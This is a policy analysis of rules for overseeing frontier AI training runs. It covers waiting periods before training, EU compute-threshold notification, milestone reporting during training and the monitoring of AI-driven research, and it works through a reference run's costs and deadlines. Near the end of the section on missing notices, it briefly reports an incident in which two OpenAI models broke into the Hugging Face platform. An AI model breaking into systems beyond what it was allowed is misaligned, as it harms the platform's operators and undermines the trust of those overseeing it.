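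The merger rule comes from the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976. Before then, the government often sued only after two companies had combined, and courts found it hard to separate them again. The act makes the parties to a large merger notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department and then wait 30 days. During that time, either agency can make a "second request" for documents, which normally blocks the merger until 30 days after both companies have complied. If the government still objects, it has to go to court. The companies can therefore merge if the government doesn't act in time, but they can't shorten its review by answering slowly.

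Congress set a waiting period of only 15 days for cash tender offers, in which a buyer bids directly for a company's shares, because a long wait gives the company's managers time to fight the bid. In 2000 it lengthened the period after a second request from 20 days to 30. Congress seems to have set these periods more by compromise than by measuring how long a review takes.

A company may begin testing a new drug on people 30 days after the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) receives its application, unless the FDA imposes a clinical hold. A hold lasts until the company has fixed the problem to the agency's satisfaction, and the FDA has 30 days to answer each complete response from the company. Lapteva and Pariser (2016) found that the FDA placed holds on about 9% of the applications it received in 2013. This review is the closest parallel to approving a training run, since reviewers have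 to judge something potentially dangerous from a plan. But drug reviewers have results from animals and a detailed protocol, while an AI regulator would have results from small trial runs and a forecast.

The chemicals rule matters most for the choice of default, because Congress reversed the rule's original default. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before making a new chemical, and could go ahead if the EPA did not respond. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2005 that the EPA had acted to reduce the risks of about 3,600 of the 32,000 chemicals submitted. Since 2016, the EPA has had to reach a finding on each new chemical before production can start. If the EPA misses its deadline, it must refund the company's fee, but the company still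 has to wait for the finding.

The auditors found in 2023 that the EPA had typically finished fewer than 10% of these reviews within 90 days. The new default was only one cause, as the same law also gave the agency more to decide on each chemical, and the agency was short of staff. Still, treating silence as refusal would probably lead to long queues unless the regulator had enough staff.

### American bills put the check at release

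The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (U.S. Congress, 2024), which five senators introduced that December, looks more like a licensing law than any other Senate bill. It would have created a review office in the Commerce Department for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The bill contains no requirement for notice or a licence before training, although its definition of a developer suggests one by including anyone "taking steps to initiate a training run". During training, developers would have had to follow security and red-teaming standards and report how they did so.

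A developer submits the written notice only when it wants to deploy the model outside the company. The office then has 90 days from the day it accepts the notice to review it, and may prohibit deployment. Senator Hassan's office, in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, describes this as a presumption of approval. That matches the bill's text, which forbids the release only of models that the office has prohibited, so a developer could go ahead if the office never answered.

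California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, came closer to regulating the start of training. It would have required developers to have a safety plan and a means of shutting the model down before they began training, but they would not have needed anyone's permission to begin.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals now in Congress for regulating frontier AI. All three would let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would create a full licensing regime, but it would require approval before release rather than before training. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, could affect training indirectly, because it would put government evaluators inside companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. None of these measures is a waiting period before a training run.

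### What a 30-day delay would cost

If the reference run's chips are ready on day 0 but the developer has to leave them idle for 30 days, it loses 72 million chip-hours. At $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, the loss is between $108 million and $216 million, or a third of the cost of pre-training. With a million chips, the same delay would cost ten times as much, which is over three times the cost of the nine-day run it delays.

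Real losses would be much smaller, because companies can use the chips to serve users and run experiments. If that work recovered 80% of the chips' value, the delay would cost between $22 million and $43 million. Such work would waste some of a training cluster's expensive networking, so 80% may be optimistic.

The lost time could hurt a developer more than the lost money. A 30-day wait moves the release from day 180 to day 210, and the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A national rule would delay all of them equally, but not their foreign competitors. However, Anthropic delayed its own run for longer than 30 days. That is only one case, but it makes it hard to argue that a frontier developer could not survive a month's wait.

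The cost of waiting also affects how large a penalty has to be. The 2024 Senate bill set fines of at most $1 million a day. A developer who skipped a 30-day wait would therefore pay at most $30 million, which is within the range of what it would save by not waiting, even if it had other uses for the chips. A regulator would need larger fines, criminal penalties or the power to order the run to stop.

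### When the regulator is late

A review deadline is only useful if the reviewers can meet it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about a proposed check before release, which would bind developers only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity" (CAISI is the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI). A check before training would also need reviewers who could finish in time.

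The regulator's workload depends mainly on the threshold. BIS expected at most 15 companies to have training runs above 10^26 operations. If each started four such runs a year and the regulator took 30 days to review each run, about five reviews would be open at a time. The regulator could manage that many and study every run closely, whereas merger agencies have to look for the few suspicious cases. If a threshold of 10^22 produced 5,000 runs a year, about 410 reviews would be open at a time, and under the November paper's proposal, each would need inspectors from two countries on site.

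Some filings will still go unanswered, and the default decides what they cost. Let *p* be the share of unanswered runs that the regulator would rightly have refused, *H* the harm from letting one of them start, and *C* the cost of holding up a harmless one. Refusal is the better default if

p × H > (1 − p) × C

If *C* is the full $108 million to $216 million for a month of idle chips and *p* is 1%, *H* has to exceed roughly $11 billion to $21 billion. How often the regulator is late affects how much the choice of default matters, but not which default is better.

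Much of the disagreement is about *H*. Someone who believes that a single run could lead to human extinction will want silence to mean refusal even if *p* is tiny. Someone who expects the government to catch a dangerous model before its release will put *H* far lower and prefer that silence mean consent. The formula leaves out how the default affects the regulator. A regulator has less reason to hurry if silence means refusal, because the delay hurts the developer, than if silence means consent and it has to answer for whatever it let through by being late. A good compromise might be to treat silence as consent after 30 days, but let the regulator extend the deadline once, by a fixed period, if it gives reasons.

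### Filing before the chips are ready

A waiting period delays a run only if the developer could otherwise have started sooner. In the reference run, the developer has largely settled the design by day −30 but doesn't finish the trial runs until day −14. If the regulator accepts a filing based on the design, the 30-day wait ends on day 0 and training starts on schedule. If the regulator requires the final training code, as the MIRI drafts would, the developer can file only around day −14, and training starts on day 16. Leaving the chips idle for those 16 days would cost between $58 million and $115 million.

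A developer building a new cluster could file much earlier, and even a 90-day review would fit easily within the roughly two years of construction. At that stage the developer can describe the site, the chips and the security, but can say little about the model. Splitting the filing would make sense, with a long review of the facility during construction and a short review of the run once the design is firm.

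Developers may file early and vaguely to start the waiting period, or file for runs they may never carry out, just to have clearance. Merger law discourages this by requiring the parties to declare in good faith that they intend to complete the deal, starting the waiting period only once the filing is complete, and letting clearance lapse after a year. For training runs, a year is probably too long because plans change so fast; six months would be safer. A regulator could also use its power to reject incomplete filings as a way to delay runs, so it should have a few days at most to decide whether a filing is complete.

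A developer also needs to know which changes would restart the waiting period. Under both MIRI drafts, the agency approves in advance a set of small modifications that the developer can make during training as long as it reports them. A tenfold increase in chips or a new training method should require a new filing, but a correction to the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) should not.

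A developer can file for the next run while the current one is using the cluster. This is easy when runs last 90 days, but if they last nine, a 30-day wait means filing more than three runs ahead, before the developer has seen the results that would shape the design. A regulator would then have to clear a series of similar runs together, or accept that the wait slows research as well as training.

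## Notifying at the start or when a compute threshold is crossed

A regulator can also let training begin and require the developer to report it either on the first day or when the run's cumulative computation passes a threshold. Because the report describes a run already under way, its details are more certain than a plan's, and no chips sit idle while the regulator reads it.

A training run can cross a compute threshold hours or weeks after it starts. The reference run passes 10^25 FLOP on day 3, and the same run on a million chips passes it after seven hours. A smaller developer that uses 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP over 60 days, on about 6,000 chips, passes it on day 50.

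If developers must notify at the start of a run, they have to predict on day 0 whether it will be large enough to count. Notification when the threshold is crossed is based on measured compute, so it also covers runs that grow beyond their plans, but it comes very late for runs that only just exceed the threshold. EU law starts the notification period based on an estimate and uses the crossing as a fallback.

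### The European rule

Under *Article 52* of the EU AI Act, a company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market must notify the European Commission if the model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has these capabilities. The company must give notice "without delay and in any event within two weeks" after the model meets the condition or "it becomes known that it will be met".

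The Act doesn't explain when a developer "knows". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) partly address this. Under the guidelines, developers should estimate the total computation before starting a large pre-training run, since they allocate their chips beforehand. If the estimate reaches the threshold, the developer must notify within two weeks. If it doesn't, the developer must track actual and expected computation for as long as the model exists, and notify if the total later reaches the threshold. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

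Besides pre-training, developers must count post-training and the computation they use to generate private synthetic data, including samples they discard. They can leave out tests of the model, failed experiments, and the training of a "parent" model whose outputs they use to teach a smaller one. Because synthetic data is included, the count can begin before day 0. If the developer of the reference run had already used 4 × 10^24 FLOP to generate synthetic data, it would cross the threshold on day 2 instead of day 3.

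The Commission accepts estimates that the developer believes are accurate to within 30%. A developer could estimate 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith, end up using 1.04 × 10^25, and owe a notice only when it realized the run would cross the threshold. This affects few runs. The reference run is 30 times the threshold, so no plausible error would put its estimate below the threshold.

More importantly, the guidelines treat everything a developer builds on one large pre-training run as the same model. On this reading, OpenAI would have to submit only one notice for all the models it reportedly built on GPT-4o. Another company that modifies the model has to notify only if it uses more than a third of the original computation. For a model from the reference run, that is at least 10^26 FLOP, or 29 days on the whole reference cluster.

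The notice can be very short. Under the guidelines, it should include the estimated FLOP, to two significant figures, and a description of how the developer estimated it. It doesn't need to include the start date, the site, the number of chips or the expected end date. The developer may also argue in the notice that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, but its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. Training can continue too, because the Act contains no waiting period.

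### Two weeks from when?

The last permissible day for the notice is

deadline = 14 + min(K, X)

where K is the day on which the developer comes to know that the run will cross the threshold, and X is the day on which it does. The table applies this to the reference run and to the same run on ten times as many chips. The last row shows what would happen if the EU raised its threshold to 10^26 FLOP and developers gave notice only on crossing it.

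| What starts the two weeks | Notice due, 100,000 chips | Pre-training left | Notice due, 1 million chips | Pre-training left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget decision, day −180 | day −166 | all 90 days | day −166 | all 9 days |
| Chip allocation, day −28 | day −14 | all 90 days | day −14 | all 9 days |
| Firm reservation, day −14 | day 0 | 90 days | day 0 | 9 days |
| Estimate settled, day −3 | day 11 | 79 days | day 11 | none, ended 2 days before |
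| Crossing 10^25 FLOP | day 17 | 73 days | day 14 | none, ended 5 days before |
| Crossing 10^26 FLOP | day 43 | 47 days | day 17 | none, ended 8 days before |

So under the present threshold, the same two-week rule could produce a notice almost six months before the reference run starts or more than two weeks after. There is a case for the earliest date, because a developer that approves a budget for 3 × 10^26 FLOP could cut the plan by 90% and still cross 10^25. But the developer could also cancel the run, and the guidelines don't define how firm a plan must be before a crossing counts as one the developer can "reasonably foresee". The American draft had the same weakness because it never defined a plan.

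Erben and colleagues would date a developer's knowledge from the moment it commits its chips to pre-training, because by then it has a reliable estimate and hasn't yet spent most of the money. They are less clear about when this happens. The notification chapter puts it between a few days and two weeks before training starts, while the summary recommends an initial notice when the allocation is final, "typically 3-4 weeks before training begins". Once the two weeks allowed for notifying are added, the deadline could fall anywhere from 14 days before the start of training to about 11 days after it.

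A developer that wants to delay its notice has an incentive to claim it learned late that it would cross the threshold. The words "without delay" should limit this, since a notice with one number and a short explanation takes hours to write, but a regulator would find it hard to prove that a developer wasted ten days. Making the notice due by the first day of pre-training would be simpler. The developer already has to make its estimate by then, so it would lose only the two weeks.

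Continuous training has no clear first day, so Erben and colleagues suggest requiring a developer to give notice when it commits to a training programme it expects to exceed the threshold within a set period.

Without an estimate, a crossing notice can arrive after pre-training has ended even on a small cluster. This happens when

length of pre-training < 14 days / (1 − threshold / total)

For a run 30 times the threshold, the limit is about 14.5 days. For the smaller developer's run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, it is 84 days. That run crosses the threshold on day 50 and ends on day 60, but the notice isn't due until day 64. If computation is a fair guide to danger, late notice matters least for runs that only just cross the threshold. Their developers can also most easily claim that they didn't expect to cross it.

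Even the late notice dates give a regulator time to prepare tests of the finished reference model. A notice on day 17 leaves 133 days before that model is complete, and Erben and colleagues give four weeks as an example of how long it might take to set up an evaluation. But on a million chips, if post-training also became ten times faster, the model would be complete on about day 15, just after the crossing notice was due.

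### The position in December 2026

The duty to notify has applied since August 2, 2025. Under the guidelines, companies that were then training or planning a model above the threshold were expected to notify within two weeks. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market into compliance with the Act. For the first year, the Commission could not punish anyone who failed to notify. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, have them withdrawn from the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million, roughly the upper estimate of the reference run's pre-training cost.

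The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies, sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (GPAI is short for general-purpose AI). Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties.

The EU also amended the Act in 2026 through the AI Omnibus, which postpones the rules for high-risk AI systems and bans certain sexual content, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). Neither change affects notification. The Commission can change the compute threshold without a new law. Erben and colleagues recommended raising it to 10^26 FLOP because the present one captures too many older models, but the Commission seems not to have done so. That increase would move the crossing deadline for the reference run from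 day 17 to day 43, though a developer that estimated the total in advance would still have to notify just as early.

Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. As of December 2026, neither such a list nor a count of notices seems to be public, so outsiders can't tell how many developers notify the Commission, or whether they do so before or after training. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission also declined in September to say which versions of the models are available in the EU.

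### A baseline for checking

A start notice is most useful for verification if it states a start date, a site and the expected total compute. Suppose the developer of the reference run declares all three and says the run will use 100,000 chips for 90 days. The regulator can then work out that each day the cluster should use 2.4 million chip-hours and perform about 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, reaching half the total on day 45. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers, networking and cooling, the site should draw about 140 megawatts.

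Now suppose the site draws 140 megawatts for 130 days instead of 90. Either the chips ran at 28% utilisation instead of 40%, or the developer trained with 4.4 × 10^26 FLOP instead of 3.1 × 10^26, or it used the last 40 days for something else. The regulator can't tell which from power data. A utilisation of 28% is slightly below the 30 to 50% that Epoch AI gives as typical for large distributed runs, but well within the lower range that Denain and Wu assume. The regulator would have to ask for chip logs, and it would know from the notice which cluster and days to ask about.

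Declaring the figures early commits the developer to them before it knows which records the regulator will obtain. If it reported only after the run, a dishonest developer could choose a start date and compute total that fit the records the regulator already had. An early notice also lets the regulator ask a cloud provider or electricity company to keep data that it might otherwise delete.

The EU's notice is a poor baseline because it contains only the total and the method. Erben and colleagues wanted developers to add the number and type of chips, the expected utilisation, the shortest and longest likely duration, and a timeline with milestones. These details would support most of the checks above, but comparing power use also requires the site, which their list omits. They also mention a proposal that developers predict the model's test results from early evaluations. Comparing the predictions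 with the results would show how well the developer understands what it is building. The Commission can now demand such details separately, but a fuller notice would save the time each request takes.

Erben and colleagues distinguish between checking the amount of computation in a declared run and establishing that nobody has left a run undeclared. A start notice helps much more with the first task than with the second.

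For declared runs, they suggest comparing an estimate based on the chips with one based on the model's design, and perhaps with a third based on energy use. Because honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, they would treat only a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of a breach. This test is loose enough that a developer could declare 9 × 10^24 FLOP for a run of 5 × 10^25 and still pass, since an energy-based estimate would be less than six times the declared figure. The test also fails if a developer makes up all the numbers, as does Belfield's cross-check of declared plans.

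Cloud providers offer a more independent check, since they record their customers' chip use for billing. Their records give an upper limit on the size of a run. But some developers own their clusters or have close ties to the cloud provider, and others could split a run among several providers. About three-quarters of data centres are also outside Europe, so the EU would need help from foreign governments or voluntary cooperation to see most of the records.

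A regulator looking for undeclared runs has to start with the chips. Erben and colleagues suggest requiring cloud providers to identify their largest customers, and mapping big clusters from company announcements, chip sales and satellite images. A start notice helps only by accounting for some of those chips. If a company owns 500,000 chips and declares a run on 100,000 of them, the other 400,000 may be serving users, but they could also be used for an undeclared run that passes 10^25 FLOP in 18 hours at 40% utilisation. A low threshold makes the search harder because many more companies could afford a run that reaches it. At the chip prices used for the reference run, 10^25 FLOP costs only about $11 million to $21 million.

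### What a missing notice proves

A company that hasn't notified the Commission may have no run above the threshold. It may have one but still be within the two-week notification period, or have counted its computation differently from the Commission. It may also believe that the law doesn't apply. The Act excludes models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a legal analysis on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, argues that this leaves a gap for powerful models that developers never intend to release.

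The European Commission's *General FAQ* narrows the gap. It states that a company also places a model on the market if it uses the model internally in a way that is essential to a product or service for others, or that affects people's rights in the EU. This would probably cover a model that runs part of a company's service, but it might not cover one that only helps the company's own researchers. On day 0, a developer can also still say in good faith that it hasn't decided whether to release its model.

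How much silence tells a regulator depends on how often developers comply. If *c* is the share of developers with a notifiable run who report it on time, then once the deadline has passed

odds of a run after silence = odds before × (1 − c)

Suppose the regulator thinks there is a 50% chance that a company has started such a run. If 90% of developers comply, the lack of a notice lowers that chance to 9%. If half comply, the chance falls only to 33%. Nobody outside the Commission can estimate the compliance rate without a public count of notices, and compliance is probably lowest among developers with something to hide. The lack of a notice is therefore weak evidence that there is no run. It is strong evidence of a breach only if other information shows that there is a run and that the law covers it.

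That information can take months to appear. In the reference run, a developer that stays silent isn't clearly in breach of the two-week limit until day 12 if it settled its estimate on day −3, or until day 18 if only the crossing counts. On a million chips, pre-training would be over before the developer could be in breach. Once the deadline has passed, somebody still has to find the run. An employee could report it the same week through the AI Office's whistleblower tool, and a regulator that already tracked the cluster might ask about a change in its use. Otherwise the first good clue may be the model's release on day 180, when outsiders can use its test scores to estimate roughly how much computation went into it.

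The Commission has few people to look for such clues. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. In November, nonprofits, politicians and researchers complained in an open letter that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computation (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarizes the letter). Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, had already complained that the EU learned from a company's blog post that two OpenAI models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. That case involved an incident rather than a missing notice, but a regulator that learns of a break-in this way is also unlikely to find an unreported training run quickly.

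If the Commission finds an unreported model, it can designate the model as having systemic risk and fine the developer for failing to notify. The developer's other duties then apply retroactively from when the model met the condition. This gives developers some reason to report late rather than never, but the regulator still loses the weeks in which it might have examined the run.

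## Reporting at milestones during training

A developer submits a milestone report while training continues, so the report can include the computation used so far, changes to the plan, and the results of tests on a saved copy of the model. A notice given on day 0 can only describe the run the developer expects. Milestone reports also let a regulator see whether the model is improving faster than the developer forecast. How much the regulator misses between reports depends on whether milestones are set by date, amount of computation or measured ability.

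### Dates, computation and abilities

With a report every 30 days, the developer of the reference run reports on days 30, 60 and 90, and then on days 120 and 150 during post-training. Each report gives the computation used so far, the latest test results and the expected finishing date, and anyone can tell when a report is late. But the reporting dates don't depend on how fast the training is. By day 30, the reference run has already used 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold, and the same run on a million chips would have finished pre-training.

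Milestones in computation keep pace with the cluster. A rule could require a report at 10^25 FLOP and another each time the total doubles. Doubling suits the way models improve, because going from 10 to 20 × 10^25 FLOP tends to help about as much as going from 1 to 2 × 10^25. The reports fall on

day = 10^25 × 2^k / (3.4 × 10^24), for k = 0, 1, 2, ...

which gives days 3, 6, 12, 23 and 47. The next would fall on day 94, but pre-training ends on day 90. That leaves 43 days without a report, in which the run uses about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, almost half of its total.

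This is close to the worst case. If a report is due each time total compute grows by a factor of r, the share of the run after the last report is at most 1 − 1/r, or half when reports come at each doubling. The average share for doubling is about 28% if the final sizes of runs are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. With a factor of 1.5, the reference run would produce nine reports instead of five, the last on day 75. Equal steps of 5 × 10^25 FLOP would leave even less of a large run after the last report, but would produce no report for a run that stays below the first step.

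A rule can also require a report when the model first shows a particular ability, such as breaking into a realistic computer network without help. This tracks danger more directly than dates or FLOP do. But nobody knows what the model can do until somebody tests it, so

longest delay = time between tests + time to run and score them + time allowed to report

If tests are weekly, scoring takes three days and the reporting deadline is four business days (up to six calendar days), a report can come up to 16 days after the model reaches a milestone. The reference cluster adds 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP in that time. The rule also has to set the testing schedule, or a developer could avoid reporting by not testing.

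| Rule | Reports in pre-training, 100,000 chips | Longest wait | Same run on 1 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 30 days | days 30, 60, 90 | 30 days | no report before pre-training ends on day 9 |
| Each doubling from 10^25 FLOP | days 3, 6, 12, 23, 47 | 43 days | five reports by day 5, then 4 days without one |
| Every 5 × 10^25 FLOP | days 15, 29, 44, 59, 73, 88 | 15 days | a report every 35 hours |
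| Ability shown, with weekly tests | whenever a test detects it | 16 days after the model gains the ability | probably none before pre-training ends |
| Each doubling, or 30 days after the last report if sooner | days 3, 6, 12, 23, 47, 77 | 30 days | same as for doubling |

The combined rule in the last row works well for the reference cluster but adds one report. On a million chips, it would require three reports in the first 28 hours. No team can test a model properly at that pace, so the early reports would have to be automatic readings of the computation used, with tests at only one or two points in the run.

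### What a partly trained model can show

Developers save checkpoints anyway, so the extra work lies in testing them. The easiest thing to measure is the loss, the model's average error in predicting text it has not seen. Before a large run, developers usually train a series of small models and fit a curve, known as a scaling law, to their losses:

loss = E + A × C^(−α)

C is the computation, E is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes, and A and α are constants found by fitting the curve. If α is 0.15, each doubling of computation cuts the removable part of the loss by about 10%. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 describes using such a curve to predict the model's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of its computation.

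If the reference run's loss on day 47 is well below the forecast, the new data or methods are working better than the developer expected, and the finished model will probably be stronger than the start notice suggested. A loss above the forecast points to a fault or a longer run. The forecast has to be for the same point in the run, because developers lower the learning rate towards the end of training and often save their best data until then, and both reduce the loss. A checkpoint taken before then therefore looks worse than a finished model trained with the same amount of computation. A developer can correct for this by copying the checkpoint and finishing the copy's training in a short side run.

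Regulators can learn little about a model's particular abilities from its loss. A score for predicting unseen code, such as those Raschka discussed, doesn't show whether the model can find and exploit a security flaw. Testers have to check that by giving the checkpoint tasks to perform, but a model that has only been pre-trained is bad at following instructions.

Such tests can miss large changes, as an experiment that the Chinese company DeepSeek described in January 2025 shows. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to its base model V3, and the score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest for school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Scher and colleagues put V3 at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP and R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built on it, at about 4 × 10^24. That is less than a doubling, so a rule that counted doublings from the base model would not have required DeepSeek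 to report the change.

Researchers disagree about how much of this ability is new. A team at Tsinghua University found in April 2025 that base models could solve as many problems as their RL-trained versions, or more, if they had enough attempts. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, then

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem, a single attempt almost always fails, but a hundred attempts succeed at least once 87% of the time. Testers could therefore look for early signs of an ability in a checkpoint by letting it try each problem many times. This works best for mathematics and code, where a program can check every answer. It is less promising for tasks that take several hours, because a base model is likely to go wrong early in every attempt.

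Tools widen the gap further, because a checkpoint tested alone has no scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) argues that frontier systems get their capabilities from a combination of the base model, computation and scaffolding. The example safety framework by METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests AI models, calls for state-of-the-art elicitation, meaning a serious effort to get a model's best performance, so that testers don't underestimate it.

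Finding a dangerous capability at a checkpoint is therefore much more informative than not finding one. If the model can already break into a network on day 47, the finished model almost certainly can too, but a failed attempt on day 47 tells the regulator little about what the model will be able to do on day 150.

Counting FLOP makes post-training even easier to overlook. At 10% utilisation, the reference run's post-training would bring the total to 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP on about day 104, triggering a sixth doubling report. No further report would be due before the model is finished on day 150. A separate count for post-training, starting at 10^24 FLOP, would give six reports between days 91 and 127. The MIRI drafts also limit post-training separately, to 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of their limit for whole training runs.

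### From compute multiples to the EU's trigger points

The first company policies tied tests to multiples of "effective compute", which is computation adjusted for better algorithms. Anthropic promised in September 2023 to test its models after every fourfold increase, and OpenAI's draft framework that December called for tests after every twofold increase. Google DeepMind aimed for every sixfold increase in May 2024. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also planned tests after every three months of progress in fine-tuning, so they knew that computation would miss some gains. If we count plain FLOP from 10^25, a fourfold rule would require tests of the reference run on days 3, 12 and 47. A sixfold rule would require tests on days 3 and 18, with none in the remaining 72 days of pre-training.

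Companies have since moved towards testing when they finish a new model, change one significantly or reach a set date. In its February 2026 policy, for example, Anthropic promises risk reports every three to six months. The older rules governed companies' own tests and did not by themselves give a regulator any results.

The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act, lets each company choose its own milestones. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories run "lighter-touch model evaluations", such as automated tests, at trigger points throughout a model's life. They can define these points by time, training computation, stage of development, who has access, computation used when the model runs, or the tools the model can reach, but they must describe and justify their choice in a safety framework. They must also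 complete a full risk assessment before the model goes on the market, when something materially undermines the company's case that the risks are acceptable, and usually every six months for the company's most capable models.

The table shows the latest date for each document if the reference run's developer gives its Article 52 notice on day −14 or on day 17.

| Document | Deadline in the Code | Reference run |
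|---|---|---|
| Safety framework confirmed | four weeks after the Article 52 notice, and two weeks before market release | day 14 or day 45 |
| AI Office gets the framework | five business days after confirmation | about day 21 or day 52 |
| AI Office gets the Model Report | by market release | day 180 |
| Full Model Report, if the company sends an interim version first | up to 15 business days later | about day 201 |

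A company that already has a framework only needs to keep it up to date. In either case, if the developer runs a test on day 47, the Code doesn't require it to send the AI Office the results then. The office first receives them in the Model Report, unless it asks for them earlier or a serious incident leads to their disclosure. Under the Code, development may proceed only if the risks are acceptable, and during training the company itself makes that judgment. The trigger points therefore set when the company tests its model, but only the last one requires a report to the office.

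The Code provides some early warning about the next model. In its Model Report, a company has to outline how it intends to develop the model further over the next six months, including with the help of other AI systems, and how more advanced models may differ. In its framework, it has to estimate when it will reach its next tier of risk. If the developer of the reference run updates the report on its previous model during the six months before day 0, the AI Office should learn roughly what is coming. A company can skip the six-monthly update if the model hasn't changed, if it will release a more capable one within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to one already assessed.

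Few other laws require more during training. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares nine state bills, codes and voluntary commitments, and finds four duties in all of them: a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation. These shared duties don't include regular reports to a regulator during a run.

### Summaries in California, checkpoints in the treaty drafts

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets reporting dates for risks from a model's use, not for its training. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large frontier developer to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessments it has made of catastrophic risk from using its frontier models internally. Summaries are due every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" that the developer gives the office in writing. The California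 Assembly analysis of the bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. Developers can file the summaries confidentially through a portal linked from the office's page on the law, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

If staff use the reference model only from day 150 to day 180, there is about a one-in-three chance that a quarterly date falls before release. If they start using a checkpoint on day 90, it is almost certain. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, the report of an expert workshop, found that companies often use new models for their own AI research before releasing them. But the clause requires a summary of whatever assessments exist, and doesn't itself set when the developer must carry out assessments. It also doesn't cover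 a checkpoint that nobody uses, however capable.

Both MIRI treaty drafts let the international authority monitor the training runs they allow. The state must give the authority checkpoints on request, including the finished model, and report small pre-approved changes as the developer makes them. If monitoring reveals worrying abilities or behavior, the authority can order a pause.

Access on request has an advantage over a fixed schedule, because the developer doesn't know which checkpoint the inspectors will want and can't prepare a harmless-looking one for the date. However, neither draft's article on training sets a deadline for handing over a checkpoint or requires the developer to keep old ones. Both leave the details of monitoring to an unwritten annex. Storing old checkpoints would cost very little compared with 100,000 chips. A trillion parameters at two bytes each take up 2 terabytes,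 so 90 daily copies would need 180 terabytes. The developer could also send the authority a cryptographic hash of each copy, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. Inspectors could then check that a checkpoint they receive on day 60 is the one the developer saved on day 47.

### When AI systems do the research

All these milestones depend on progress happening within an identifiable run. That becomes less reliable as AI systems take over research, because they can improve algorithms, data and post-training through thousands of small experiments, none of which comes near a threshold. Epoch AI estimates that algorithmic efficiency triples every year. If automated research quadrupled that pace, efficiency would triple every quarter, and a report on FLOP would show no change.

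Experts at the CSET workshop disagreed about how likely such an acceleration is, but the report calls automation a potential source of "major strategic surprise". Two American proposals from 2026 would have the government track it.

*Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from the Office of Rep. George Whitesides, describes the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a House bill from Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican. The bill would direct CAISI to monitor how well AI systems can research and develop later models on their own. Federal evaluators could ask companies for internal figures on AI-driven development, including estimates of how much work no human reviewed and the methods used to make those estimates. Government tests before a model's release would also have to cover autonomous research.

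On this description, the bill has no reporting schedule, so the government would get the figures only when it asked for them. The power to ask is also tied to CAISI's voluntary testing agreements with companies. CSIS lists five companies with such agreements: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. A developer without one might not have to provide any figures.

The other proposal, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), does set a schedule. It borrows from the rules for companies listed on American stock exchanges, which publish quarterly accounts and announce major events within days. Every quarter, developers would file confidential reports on the automation of their AI research, and they would file again within four business days of discovering a material change. The duty would cover any company that has trained or begun training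 a model of at least 10^26 FLOP and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The developer of the reference run would already be covered on day 0 if it had spent that much by then, and would stay covered between runs.

In their filings, companies would mainly report figures that an auditor can check, above all the share of computation that goes to autonomous work. If AI agents run experiments on 200,000 of a company's million chips, the share is 20%, and an auditor should be able to confirm it from the cluster's job records. Companies' estimates of how many researchers' hours the agents replace would only supplement these figures. Companies would also report what share of AI output humans examine, whether they can still step in before others build on the work, and whether its volume leaves them time to check it properly.

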